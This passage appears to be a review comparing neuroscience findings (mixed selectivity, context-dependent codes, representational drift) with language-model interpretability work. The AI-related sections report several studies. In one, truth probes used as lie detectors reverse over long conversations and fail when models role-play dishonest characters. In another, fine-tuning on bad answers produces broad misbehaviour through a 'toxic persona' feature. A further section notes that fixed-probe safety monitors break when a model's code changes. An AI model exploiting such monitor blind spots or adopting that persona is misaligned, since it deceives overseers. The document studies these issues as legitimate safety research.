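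His most direct evidence against superposition comes from InceptionV1, a vision model. He retrained it with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were why neurons mix meanings, the smaller networks should have squeezed more unrelated things into each neuron. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. Whether a neuron is easy to interpret is a judgement, so it would be good to have people who don't know the hypothesis label these neurons.

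Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and has a commercial interest in models being understandable. But he also helped make the original case for superposition and is now arguing against his own earlier reading of the evidence.

In November, his colleagues published more detailed measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. When the team set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each pass through the model, the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose by 2.9%. They then traced what made each neuron fire and what later neurons did with its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had one mode,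 or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were polysemantic.

The team also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The judge predicted the neuron's activity token by token where it fired strongly. Putting these predictions in place of the real activity repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
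- **Input synthesis.** A model used the description to write new text, which made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Simulation is the hardest of these to pass with a vague description, because the predicted values have to work inside the model. Detection is much easier. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time, both for passages where it fires and for passages where it doesn't. Among 1,000 ordinary passages, the judge would usually flag the one where the neuron fires, but would also wrongly flag about 50 others. If a neuron responds only to the Titanic, the description "ships" could do very well against random text but would do badly against passages about other ships, which would make a better test.

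In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) ask what a neuron contributes to the model's output, rather than what activates it. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activity. They describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little to do with each other, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automatically generated description of when the neuron is active did not mention "John".

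In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. This is evidence against superposition in what neurons write, because a neuron that served two unrelated features would often add a useless concept along with the useful one. The figure depends on how well their tool translates vectors into concepts, and it is weaker evidence about inputs. Because w never changes, later layers need other neurons to distinguish text about software from text about scripture.

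### Objections to the new numbers

Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation researchers count and on what they regard as "one thing". The Titanic neuron, for example, responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. One researcher could call this a neuron for the Titanic with some noise, another could call it a neuron for the age of steam, and a third could list three jobs. When Cammarata looked closely at the neuron's apparently unrelated jobs, he found that it often detected that "boat" was about to come next, which the tool had missed because it only looked at earlier text. But almost any two things have something in common, so a researcher who keeps looking for a link will usually find one. A proposed link is much more convincing if it predicts how the neuron will respond to an input nobody has tried.

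Neuroscientists have learned to be careful about ignoring weak or untidy responses, because in the prefrontal recordings these carried information about the task. Tigges and colleagues have better grounds for ignoring weak activations, because they removed them all at once and measured how much the model's performance dropped. Still, a small average drop could hide a large one on rare kinds of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests trying gibberish, patterns the model must learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. People most want explanations of a model in unusual situations like these.

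The sparsity result also comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed per token still rose.

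| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are hundreds of times larger than the 200 neurons in the grammar experiment because here the model has to predict every next token nearly as well as before, which is much harder than preserving a preference between two verb forms. A complete explanation of one prediction by a large model might therefore involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each had a perfect label.

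inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% leaves out a "shared expert", which processes every token. With the shared expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. And in two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router. An expert's neurons only receive the tokens that the router sends them, so they can look like specialists because the router has already done the sorting.

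None of these figures directly measures how many meanings a neuron has. A neuron can be active very rarely and still respond to many things, as the concept cells in human patients probably do.

Other evidence still favours looking beyond neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which the network's activity varies most. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently fired on the same inputs. If the data determined one role for each neuron, we might expect more neurons to recur across models. But neurons could also fail to recur because networks divide the same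 work differently, with one training run producing a neuron for ships and another producing separate neurons for liners and ferries.

Superposition may also be common in one part of a model and rare in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, which has fewer dimensions than an MLP has neurons and so needs more compression. She argues that it would create too much interference in the MLP neurons. The toy models do not settle this. One of them seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* attributes its advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs and finds that it disappears without that mixing.

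Even if each neuron had a single meaning, neurons would still have to communicate through the residual stream, where many directions overlap. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that two parts of a model can appear strongly connected in the weights merely because their directions overlap, even if they are never active on the same text. A researcher who understood every neuron could therefore still be wrong about which neurons work together.

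### A new neuron doctrine?

The 2026 results resemble Barlow's neuron doctrine in some ways. Barlow took faster firing to mean greater certainty, and Tigges and colleagues find that the model depends most on a neuron's strongest activations, which are also the easiest to describe. Searching for text that makes a neuron fire as strongly as possible is also much like showing a cell one picture after another until it responds.

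An important difference is that the new studies also examine how a neuron affects the rest of the network. Neuroscientists have long known that they need this information. In 1988 Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski trained a small network to work out the curvature of surfaces from their shading, but its hidden units responded to images much like the V1 cells that researchers usually call edge or bar detectors. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that a neuron's function depends partly on its connections to later neurons, which they called its projective field. The projective field is very hard to measure in a brain, but anyone with a language model's weights can read off the vector w for every neuron and test its effect by changing the neuron's activity.

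AI researchers can also examine every neuron in a model, so they don't have to rely on whichever cells an electrode picks up. They claim less than Barlow, who thought a few active neurons could account for what we perceive. Shone and Dunlap find that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact. These neurons form a population code whose members are individually easy to describe, which is compatible with much of what neuroscientists have found since they stopped focusing on single cells.

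The new studies leave open the possibility that artificial neurons have the kind of mixing that neuroscientists found in the cortex. For example, the hypothetical neuron that responds to "Nobel" followed by "Peace" and makes "Prize" more likely would seem to have one job to an AI researcher who read the texts on which it was most active. A neuroscientist who presented the two words separately and together would find that the response to the pair was much larger than the sum of the responses to each word, and would say that the neuron had nonlinear mixed selectivity. Both would be right, so 90% of neurons could have one main job while most of them were also nonlinearly mixed. Researchers could test this by writing texts that vary two properties independently and measuring γ for each neuron, as neuroscientists do with shapes and colours.

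## Activity whose meaning depends on context

In the formula r = r₀ + αa + βb + γab, a and b stood for an object's shape and colour, but b can also stand for the situation. It might be 0 when an animal is doing one task and 1 when it is doing another. Replacing a circle with a square then changes the neuron's firing rate by α in the first task and by α + γ in the second. If α is 5 and γ is −10, the neuron fires faster for squares in the first task and for circles in the second.

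A neural code depends on context if, when the task or situation changes, the same activity corresponds to a different variable or the same variable corresponds to different activity. A rule for reading the code that was learned in one situation can then give wrong answers in another. Mixed selectivity within one task is a different problem. A neuron that fires only for red squares is awkward to summarise, but a single rule describes it on every trial.

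We can test for this by training a decoder in one context and using it in another. If its accuracy falls to chance, the information has disappeared or taken a form the decoder can't read. If it does worse than chance, as it would with the neuron above, the code has reversed. The result applies only to the activity the decoder uses. A second neuron might respond more to squares in both tasks, and a decoder that relied on it would work in both.

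A context can last for only part of a trial. In *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017) studied monkeys that had to remember where a spot had appeared. The activity pattern for a given location changed as the monkeys went from seeing the spot to remembering it, but the relations between the patterns for different locations stayed the same. A task can also change only the strength of a code. *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems* gives an example from recognition and recall tasks like those in Rigotti and colleagues' study. Before a recognition test, cells selective for the second object were more active than cells selective for the first, but before a recall test the two groups were equally active.

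### Two judgements about the same dots

The best-known experiment on context in the prefrontal cortex found more stability than one might expect. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) showed two monkeys clouds of red and green dots drifting left or right. The monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. A cue indicated whether to judge the main direction of motion or the main colour, so the same dots could require different answers. The monkeys learned to ignore the irrelevant property almost completely.

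A common explanation was that the brain filters out the irrelevant signal before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. To test this, the team recorded from 388 single neurons and 1,014 small clusters of neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps to select eye movements. The activity of individual neurons reflected a mix of motion, colour, context and the coming choice, so the team treated the activity of the whole population as a point in a space and used regression to find one direction in that space for each variable.

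The activity still carried the irrelevant signal. Strong motion that the monkey was ignoring pushed the activity further along the motion direction than moderate motion that it was judging, yet the ignored motion barely affected the choice. The directions for motion, colour and choice were also nearly the same in both contexts. But one monkey's colour signal was hard to separate from its choice signal, so early filtering of irrelevant colour remains possible in that monkey.

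To find out how the same signal could affect the choice in one context but not in the other, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial network, whose units feed back into one another, on a similar task and analyzed how the network solved it. When the network receives no dots, its activity can rest anywhere along a line, and its position on the line reflects the evidence so far for one choice over the other. A pulse of motion pushes the activity off the line, and the activity then slides back. If u is the push, the lasting movement along the line is approximately s · u, where s is what they call the selection vector. The context changes s, so the same push can move the activity along the line in one context but not in the other.

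For example, let the first coordinate be the position along the line and the second the distance from it, and suppose a pulse of motion pushes the activity by u = (1, 1). If s = (1, 1) when motion is relevant, the activity settles 2 units along the line, so the pulse counts fully towards the decision. If s = (1, −1) when colour is relevant, the activity returns to where it started and the same pulse has no effect on the decision.

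This mechanism comes from the artificial network, and the brain may work differently. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted simpler models to prefrontal recordings from monkeys and found two that did equally well. Context changed the dynamics in one model and subtly changed the inputs in the other.

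The stability of the directions matters more for interpretation, because what a direction correlates with can stay the same while its effect on behaviour changes. The label "motion" would be correct for the motion direction in both contexts, but "evidence for the choice" would be correct only when the monkey was judging motion.

### A location code that partly changes with the task

In other experiments, the code itself changed. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* (Mouille, Gaillard and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from the frontal eye fields of two monkeys that did three tasks in each session. In two of the tasks, the monkey had to watch one of four locations and release a bar when the light there brightened. The cue for where to watch appeared at the location itself in one task and near the centre of the screen in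 the other. In the third, the monkey had to remember a location and then look at it.

After the cue, 60% of the recording channels responded to both location and task, and in 22% of channels the effect of location depended on the task. Across the population, location accounted for 52% of the explained variance regardless of task, task for 26% regardless of location, and the combination of the two for 20%. A readout could therefore use much of the location code in all three tasks, but part of the code was specific to each task.

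For the channels in which location and task interacted, the team compared the two locations that drove each channel most strongly. Between the central-cue task and the memory task, 69% of channels kept at least one of their top two locations. Two pairs picked at random from four locations would share at least one 83% of the time, so both top locations changed more often than we would expect if a channel's preferences in the two tasks were unrelated.

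It is less clear what "task" means here, because the tasks differed in several ways that might each explain part of the effect. The monkeys answered with a hand in the attention tasks and with their eyes in the memory task. The screen showed four landmarks throughout the attention tasks but not in the memory task. The memory task also always came last, because the monkeys refused to go back to the other tasks after it.

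### A "factual" direction that reverses

A language model's context is the text it has already processed. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a direction for factuality keeps its meaning as that text grows. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They gave it yes/no questions followed by either "Yes" or "No", and trained a probe on the residual stream at the answer token to distinguish factual answers from non-factual ones. If φ is the probe's score, the margin for a question is

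φ(factual answer) − φ(non-factual answer)

A negative margin means that the probe rates the wrong answer as more factual.

The team first told the model in a short prompt that it was "opposite day", then gave it two questions with false answers. The margin became negative for science questions absent from the probe's training data, and a similar probe for ethics also reversed. The first probe may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. To rule this out, the team added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the probe had to identify true answers with or without the prompt.

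The improved probe still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In another, it made claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. By the end of each conversation, the margin was negative for questions about that conversation's topic but had changed little for general science questions. The model's answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. The chakra result is more convincing than the consciousness result, because people disagree about the right answer to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?"

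Several further tests narrow down the cause:

- Other models or people had written these conversations, but the probe also reversed when the team held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself.
- In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the scores switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking.
- A story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect, and a story about a conscious language model had a modest one.
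- When the team added an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras, the margin partly recovered.
- The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed a somewhat weaker effect, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

The team also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activity to change its behaviour. They used a different direction, read just before the answer, that predicted whether the model would say "Yes". With no earlier conversation, steering made "Yes" more likely on the chakra questions, but after the chakra conversation, the same steering made "No" more likely. On the consciousness questions, it had similar effects with and without the conversation. Because the steering experiment used a different direction at a different token, it doesn't show whether the "factual" direction influences the model's answers.

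### Has the code changed, or was the label wrong?

The direction may have stood for "true" before the reversal and for something else afterward. Or it may have stood for "true within this conversation" all along, and researchers mislabeled it because the two usually coincide, like ripeness and redness in the apple example.

The second description, "true within this conversation," fits much of Lampinen and colleagues' evidence. The scores changed with the speaker in the argument, and those for general science were mostly unaffected, as we would expect if a conversation about chakras doesn't imply that sound can cross a vacuum. But the description could fit any result if we decide what it means after seeing the scores, so we need to draw predictions from it that could turn out to be wrong.

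One such prediction is that false statements should look true when the model plays someone who believes them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this with 15 historical characters. It compared false statements that people of the character's time accepted with false statements the character would have rejected on the same topics. For Darwin, one of the accepted statements was that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves.

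When prompted to play a character, Llama 3.3 70B answered questions about its identity in character every time. Yet the probe's scores for the character's false beliefs stayed close to its scores for other false statements. The scores differed slightly in the expected direction for all 15 characters, but came nowhere near reversing. Training the model on 300 in-character answers moved the scores for the false beliefs only 5% of the way from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. A more intensive form of character training moved them 12% of the way.

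So "true" doesn't predict the chakra result, and neither does "true within this conversation" predict the Darwin result, unless describing a character is too little to establish what is true in the conversation. The results may differ because the studies used different models and probes, or because Lampinen and colleagues tested topics that the conversation had already covered at length. Sturgeon and colleagues put their statements in the user's turn, but they got similar results with statements in the model's turn, so placement is unlikely to explain the difference. Running both sets of prompts on one model with one probe would be a good first step toward explaining it.

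A model may also have several directions related to truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) told a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, then labelled false statements "honest" because the user expected them. They measured how often a probe scored an "honest" statement above a "dishonest" one. This rate should be near 0 for a probe that tracks literal truth and near 1 for one that tracks what the user expects. It was about 0.55 for probes trained on ordinary truths, so they did not cleanly track either. A probe trained on all the team's datasets did well on every one, including this one. A direction that fits the context-dependent label therefore exists, but training on ordinary truths doesn't find it.

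To decide between the two descriptions of the reversal, researchers could vary two things independently. Let w be 1 if a statement is true in the world, and c be 1 if it is true within the conversation. People who haven't seen the probe's scores would read each conversation and decide c in advance. For each conversation, researchers would then fit

score = r₀ + αw + βc + γwc

In ordinary conversations w and c are always equal, so the data can't separate their effects. Role plays can supply all four combinations. If the direction consistently tracks "true within this conversation", β should be large and α and γ close to zero in every role play, including new ones. If the code changes, the coefficients should differ between conversations, and no single set of coefficients will predict the scores in a new one.

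The experiment would also have to separate what is true in the conversation from what the model is about to say. *Abstract deliberation by visuomotor neurons in prefrontal cortex* (Charlton and Goris, 2024) describes a solution to a similar problem in monkeys that judged whether a pattern tilted clockwise or anticlockwise. The monkeys answered by looking at a matching target, but the two targets swapped sides at random, so the same judgement could require an eye movement in either direction. In 88 of 116 averaged recordings, the signal for the judgement began to rise before the signal for the movement. Researchers could have a language model answer "A" or "B" and randomly swap which letter means "true". They could also include characters who lie about what they believe.

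### Stating where a label holds

Whichever description is right, the label "factual" was too broad. Lampinen and colleagues tested their probe on questions they had left out of its training, but these were general questions too, so they couldn't reveal the problem with chakras. A label is valid only for the models, token positions, topics and situations in which it has passed a test.

A fuller claim about this probe would be that its direction separates true from false answers to general questions at the answer token in Gemma 3 27B, both with no earlier conversation and after the two conversations tested. It fails on questions about the topics of those conversations. This limits its use as a lie detector, because it would classify false answers as true in the conversations where the model had started to give them. Lampinen and colleagues did not test SAE features, but they argue that these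 need the same caution because researchers usually assume that a feature means the same thing throughout a text.

Training a probe on more varied data can extend the range of contexts in which it works. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a standard truth probe did little better than chance when models played characters who give false answers. Reading the activity at the end of the turn helped, as did training the probe on text in chat format and on questions that the model had to answer with the opposite of the truth. But Lampinen and colleagues had included similar opposite-day examples in their training data, and their probe still reversed, so each extension needs to be tested separately.

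Some probes still work when the context changes. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models by instructing each model to be at one extreme or the other. Because the scores had changed most between the first two turns of a conversation, the paper repeated the test on turns 2 to 10 alone. The probes separated the extremes in the right direction in all 32 combinations of model and concept, 31 of them with statistical significance. For interest and impulsivity, the separation was smaller than on the first turn, so a given change in the score may not mean the same thing early and late in a conversation.

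## Codes that change over time while behaviour stays the same

The probes and neurons in the last section changed meaning when the task or conversation changed. In representational drift, neurons change meaning over time even though the task stays the same, so a correct description of a neuron can be wrong a few weeks later.

### The same maze for a month

Driscoll and colleagues studied mice that ran through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality. The colour of the walls at the start, white or black, indicated which way to turn at the end. The mice had mastered the task before the team began filming cells in the posterior parietal cortex, which helps convert what an animal sees into movement.

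On any given day, about 29% of the active neurons predicted the type of trial better than chance. Only about 2% of these neurons did so on every day the team could identify them. This change is more puzzling because mice need this region to do the task. When the team silenced it in other trained mice, their accuracy fell from about 85% to just above chance.

A decoder trained on one day's data became less accurate over the following days but still beat chance. It still worked because most of the neurons that changed had gained or lost a preference for one type of trial, and fewer than 5% switched to preferring the opposite type. A neuron that switches pushes the decoder towards the wrong answer, whereas one that loses its preference just stops helping.

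Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, looked for drift in four regions of the cortex at once. Their six mice walked around a figure-eight maze in 13 or 14 sessions over 47 days. The team identified more than 110,000 neurons in total, although it could match only about half of the cells between any two sessions. For each place in the maze, it then measured how well the pattern of activity in one session correlated with the pattern in another. If Δ is the number of sessions between them, the average correlation was roughly

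ρ = 0.505 e^(−Δ/9.5)

Sessions were about three and a half days apart, so the correlation halved about every 23 days. If part of the code were permanent, the correlation would eventually level off, but it showed no sign of doing so. The four regions changed at similar rates, and when one changed unusually fast, the others tended to as well. The task changed once, when the reward moved from the left side of the maze to the right after the tenth session.

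### How a readout can survive

Suppose a stimulus makes two neurons fire at rates of 3 and 1, and a month later it makes them fire at 1 and 3. Both neurons have changed their tuning, but a cell that adds their rates receives 4 each time and needs no adjustment. A cell that receives input from only the first neuron gets 3 and then 1, so its response to the stimulus changes.

More generally, a linear readout with weights w turns the activity r into the number w · r. If the activity changes by δ, the readout changes by w · δ. In the example, δ is (−2, 2), so the readout with weights (1, 1) changes by 0 and the one with weights (1, 0) changes by −2. The changes that leave a readout unaffected make up its null space. To be useful, a readout has to keep working despite the changes in activity for every stimulus it distinguishes.

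In a large population, most random changes lie almost entirely in the null space of any one readout. Suppose there are 100 neurons, the readout's weight vector has length 1, and each day the activity moves one unit in a random direction. After 25 days, the activity will typically be about 5 units from where it started, but the readout will have changed by only about 0.5. This error is small but keeps growing, so chance alone cannot keep a readout accurate indefinitely.

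Peters and colleagues report that the drift in their mice was consistent with an orthogonal transformation, a rotation or reflection that preserves the distances between patterns. A fixed readout can still fail after such a change, as with the tuning curves that shifted by 30°. If the two neurons above swap their rates for every stimulus, only a readout that weights them equally gives the same answers as before.

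Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, tested how far the null space explains the parietal recordings. They trained linear decoders to estimate the mouse's position, speed and heading. On the day they were trained on, the decoders' position estimates were off by 47 cm on average, compared with about 1.5 m for guessing, but the decoders did worse on other days. A single decoder fitted to many days at once worked in all four mice, though significantly less well than a separate decoder for each day.

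This multi-day decoder did better on the real data than on simulated data with random drift of similar size, so the real drift was partly confined to directions where it did little harm. But the drift also overlapped more than we would expect by chance with the directions that carried information about behaviour, so the null space is only part of the explanation. Rule and colleagues also chose the weights using data from all the days, while a cell in the brain would have to find them before most of the drift had happened.

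### Readouts that adapt

A readout can also change along with the code. Rule and colleagues calculated that changing the weights by about 12–25% per session would be enough to match the daily decoders, and they consider a change of that size feasible for real synapses. They also simulated a readout that adjusted each weight using the size of the readout's latest error. It kept up with the drift, but calculating the error required the mouse's true position.

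*Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (Micou and O’Leary, 2026) introduces a decoder that needs this information only on the first day. Neurons with similar tuning tend to fire together, so if a neuron starts firing with a different group, the decoder can infer that its tuning has changed. But if every neuron's preferred angle shifted by the same amount, the same neurons would still fire together, and the decoder could not detect the change.

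Micou and O'Leary's simulations also showed that a few large jumps in tuning are easier to follow than many small shifts, which look like noise. Recordings from the parietal and visual cortex contained more sudden jumps than a gradual random process would produce. Micou and O'Leary offer their decoder as a benchmark for what is possible, and it is still unknown whether the brain does anything similar.

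The brain may need less correction than these calculations suggest. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (Haimerl and Machens, 2025) simulates a network in which how easily each neuron fires varies but the connections stay fixed. When one neuron became less active, it inhibited its neighbours less, and their preferred stimuli shifted towards its own. Decoders fitted to one day's activity did poorly on other days, but the network's built-in readout still worked with the same weights. An experimenter's decoder can therefore fail because it relied on one day's correlations, even though the rest of the brain can still read the activity.

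### How much of the drift is behaviour?

Animals never behave in exactly the same way twice, and this accounts for some of what looks like drift. Sadeh and Clopath (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, analysed recordings from mice that watched the same film clip in two blocks more than an hour apart. V1 activity changed most in mice whose pupil size, a sign of arousal, had changed most. It stayed fairly stable in mice whose behaviour was similar in both blocks. These recordings covered hours, so we can't infer from them how much behaviour contributes to drift over weeks.

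Changes in where an animal looks may also make its neural code appear to drift. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, tracked the eyes of 14 people who viewed the same photographs in six sessions over two to four weeks. Where people looked differed more between sessions that were further apart. The team darkened the parts of each photograph that a person had neglected and fed the altered images to CORnet-S, an artificial network modelled on the visual system. The network's activity also differed more between sessions that were further apart, even though its weights never changed. The team did not record brain activity, so the study shows that changes in gaze could produce apparent drift, but not how much of the drift in real brains they explain.

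The strongest case for a stable code comes from bats. In *A stable hippocampal code in freely flying bats* (2022), Liberti, Schmid and colleagues imaged the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, while seven bats flew to feeders. Bats repeat their flight paths precisely, so the team could compare a neuron's activity on nearly identical flights. Most neurons kept their tuning for days and weeks. The average correlation fell by about 0.02 a day, but simulated neurons with perfectly stable tuning showed a similar decline when the team applied the bats' real flight paths.

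The bats also seemed to use a different code when the lights were off, because they mostly flew different routes in the dark. The difference in tuning disappeared when the team compared only the routes that the bats used in both conditions.

Better control over behaviour has not removed drift in mice. *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025) used virtual reality to keep the animals' surroundings highly reproducible and found that differences in surroundings or behaviour had no detectable effect on the rate of drift. According to IFLScience's *Memories of places drift in the brain*, only 164 of 391 place cells, which fire in particular locations, had the same preferred locations on the fifth day as on the first. Peters and colleagues found that drift slowed only slightly when they subtracted the effects of position, speed, acceleration and the force the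 mice applied. Those measurements would miss some things, such as where a mouse was looking.

An experiment on the cause of drift gives further reason to think it is real. GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026), in *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, inhibited cells in one part of the hippocampus while mice repeatedly visited familiar virtual places. This markedly reduced drift in CA1, the region that Liberti and colleagues had recorded in bats, which would be hard to explain if drift were only a result of poor measurement. Behaviour therefore accounts for some measured drift, and probably much of it in some experiments, but not all. The difference between bats and mice might come from the species, the task or how precisely the animals repeat their movements.

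### Stable movements and stable neurons

Movements that an animal has practised for years seem to require something stable in the brain. Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, looked for this stability in monkeys that made the same reaching movements for up to two years. The electrodes picked up different neurons over time, so the researchers could not simply follow single cells. Instead, they reduced each day's activity to about ten shared patterns and tracked how strong each pattern was during a reach. They call these changes in strength the latent dynamics. They then looked for the linear transformation that best matched the latent dynamics of one day to those of another.

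After the team transformed the activity in one monkey's motor cortex, the match between days was 93% as good as the match between two sets of trials from the same day. Without the transformation, it was 38% as good. A decoder of hand movements also worked almost as well across days as within a day, provided the team transformed the activity first.

We can learn little about single neurons from this result. Jensen, Kadmon Harpaz and colleagues, in *Long-term stability of single neuron activity in the motor system*, showed why using artificial networks of 250 units. They made a series of networks that produced the same output with increasingly different connections, so the activity of individual units changed along the series. When they applied the same kind of transformation, the latent dynamics looked just as stable as in networks whose units had not changed. *Preserved neural dynamics across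 animals performing similar behaviour* even reports matching latent dynamics in different mice, which share no neurons.

Jensen and colleagues recorded single neurons in six rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat had its own way of filling the gap and repeated it for weeks. The neurons' firing patterns also stayed similar for weeks, in both the motor cortex and the striatum, a deeper region that helps control learned movements. The team attributes the small changes in firing to small changes in how the rats moved.

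Titles alone are not enough to sort all these studies into "stable" and "drifting". Jensen and colleagues fitted an exponential decay to each neuron and found a median time constant of 29 days in the motor cortex. The corresponding figure for the population in Peters and colleagues' study was 9.5 sessions, or about 33 days. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first describes single neurons, many of which Jensen's team followed for only a few days, and the second describes whole patterns. But they show why a claim of stability should include a rate and a period of time.

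Even within one region, some neurons are more stable than others. Heiney, Józsa and colleagues (2026), in *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift*, found that neurons in the parietal and visual cortex tended to keep their tuning longer if other neurons carried the same information. This redundancy generally predicted stability better than how strongly a neuron was tuned, so a researcher who chose the most selective cells on the first day would not necessarily have chosen the most stable ones.

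### New versions of an AI model

A released AI model's weights stay fixed, so the same text produces essentially the same activity a year later. But the texts the model receives can change. A developer who tracked a feature's average activity might see a trend only because users had started asking about different things, much as CORnet-S's activity changed with people's gaze. The simplest check is to run the same set of texts through the model from time to time.

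Further training is the closer counterpart to changes in the brain, and it can reorganise a network even when performance stays the same. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* describes a proposal by Ratzon and colleagues that networks that continue training gradually move towards solutions with sparser activity. But developers usually fine-tune a language model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) to change its behaviour, so fine-tuning resembles learning more than drift.

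Driscoll and colleagues also studied learning by teaching two of their mice new visual cues. The mice kept performing well on the old cues, and the code for those cues drifted no faster from day to day. Cells that responded to the new cues were especially likely to have responded to the old ones in the previous ten days.

Fine-tuned language models also seem to reuse much of their existing circuitry. In 2024 Nikhil Prakash and colleagues studied how a Llama model tracks which object is in which box. Fine-tuned versions, including one trained on arithmetic, did this better but used mostly the same circuit. They improved mainly by handling information about position more effectively.

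Features can also survive fine-tuning, though not in every model. Also in 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues took sparse autoencoders trained on base models, which are trained only to predict text, and applied them to the chat versions of the same models. The autoencoders reconstructed the chat models' activity well for Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model, but not for the first version of Gemma 2B. Good reconstruction is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that each feature kept its meaning or its effect on the output.

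In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models on narrow sets of bad answers, and the models then misbehaved much more widely. They used an SAE to compare activity before and after fine-tuning and found that a "toxic persona" feature had become more active. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced misbehaviour, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced misbehaviour. The feature's effect stayed much the same after fine-tuning, but the situations that activated it changed.

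Tools for comparing versions can also make features look less stable than they are. A crosscoder is a kind of SAE that learns one dictionary for two models. In 2025 Julian Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that the usual crosscoder training method made many features look unique to the chat model even though both models had them. A different method greatly reduced the problem.

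AI researchers can give two versions of a model the same text and compare the same numbered neurons, an advantage neuroscientists lack. If fine-tuning changes the activity by δ, the score of a probe with direction v changes by v · δ, just like the readout of two neurons. Running the old probe on the new version tests whether the old direction still works, and training a new probe tests whether the information is still there. If only the new probe succeeds, the information remains, but any monitoring tool that uses the old direction needs replacing.

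If developers train the new version of a model from scratch, its neurons share no history with the old version's, even if both versions have the same name. Comparing neurons that have the same number in each version then no longer makes sense.

### What has to stay the same

How stable a neural code must be depends on what researchers claim about it. If they say a particular neuron represents left turns, that neuron's tuning has to last as long as they make the claim. In the mouse parietal cortex, most such labels would be wrong after a few weeks. A safety monitor that uses a fixed probe works only if the probe's direction keeps its meaning, but individual neurons can change as long as the changes cancel out.

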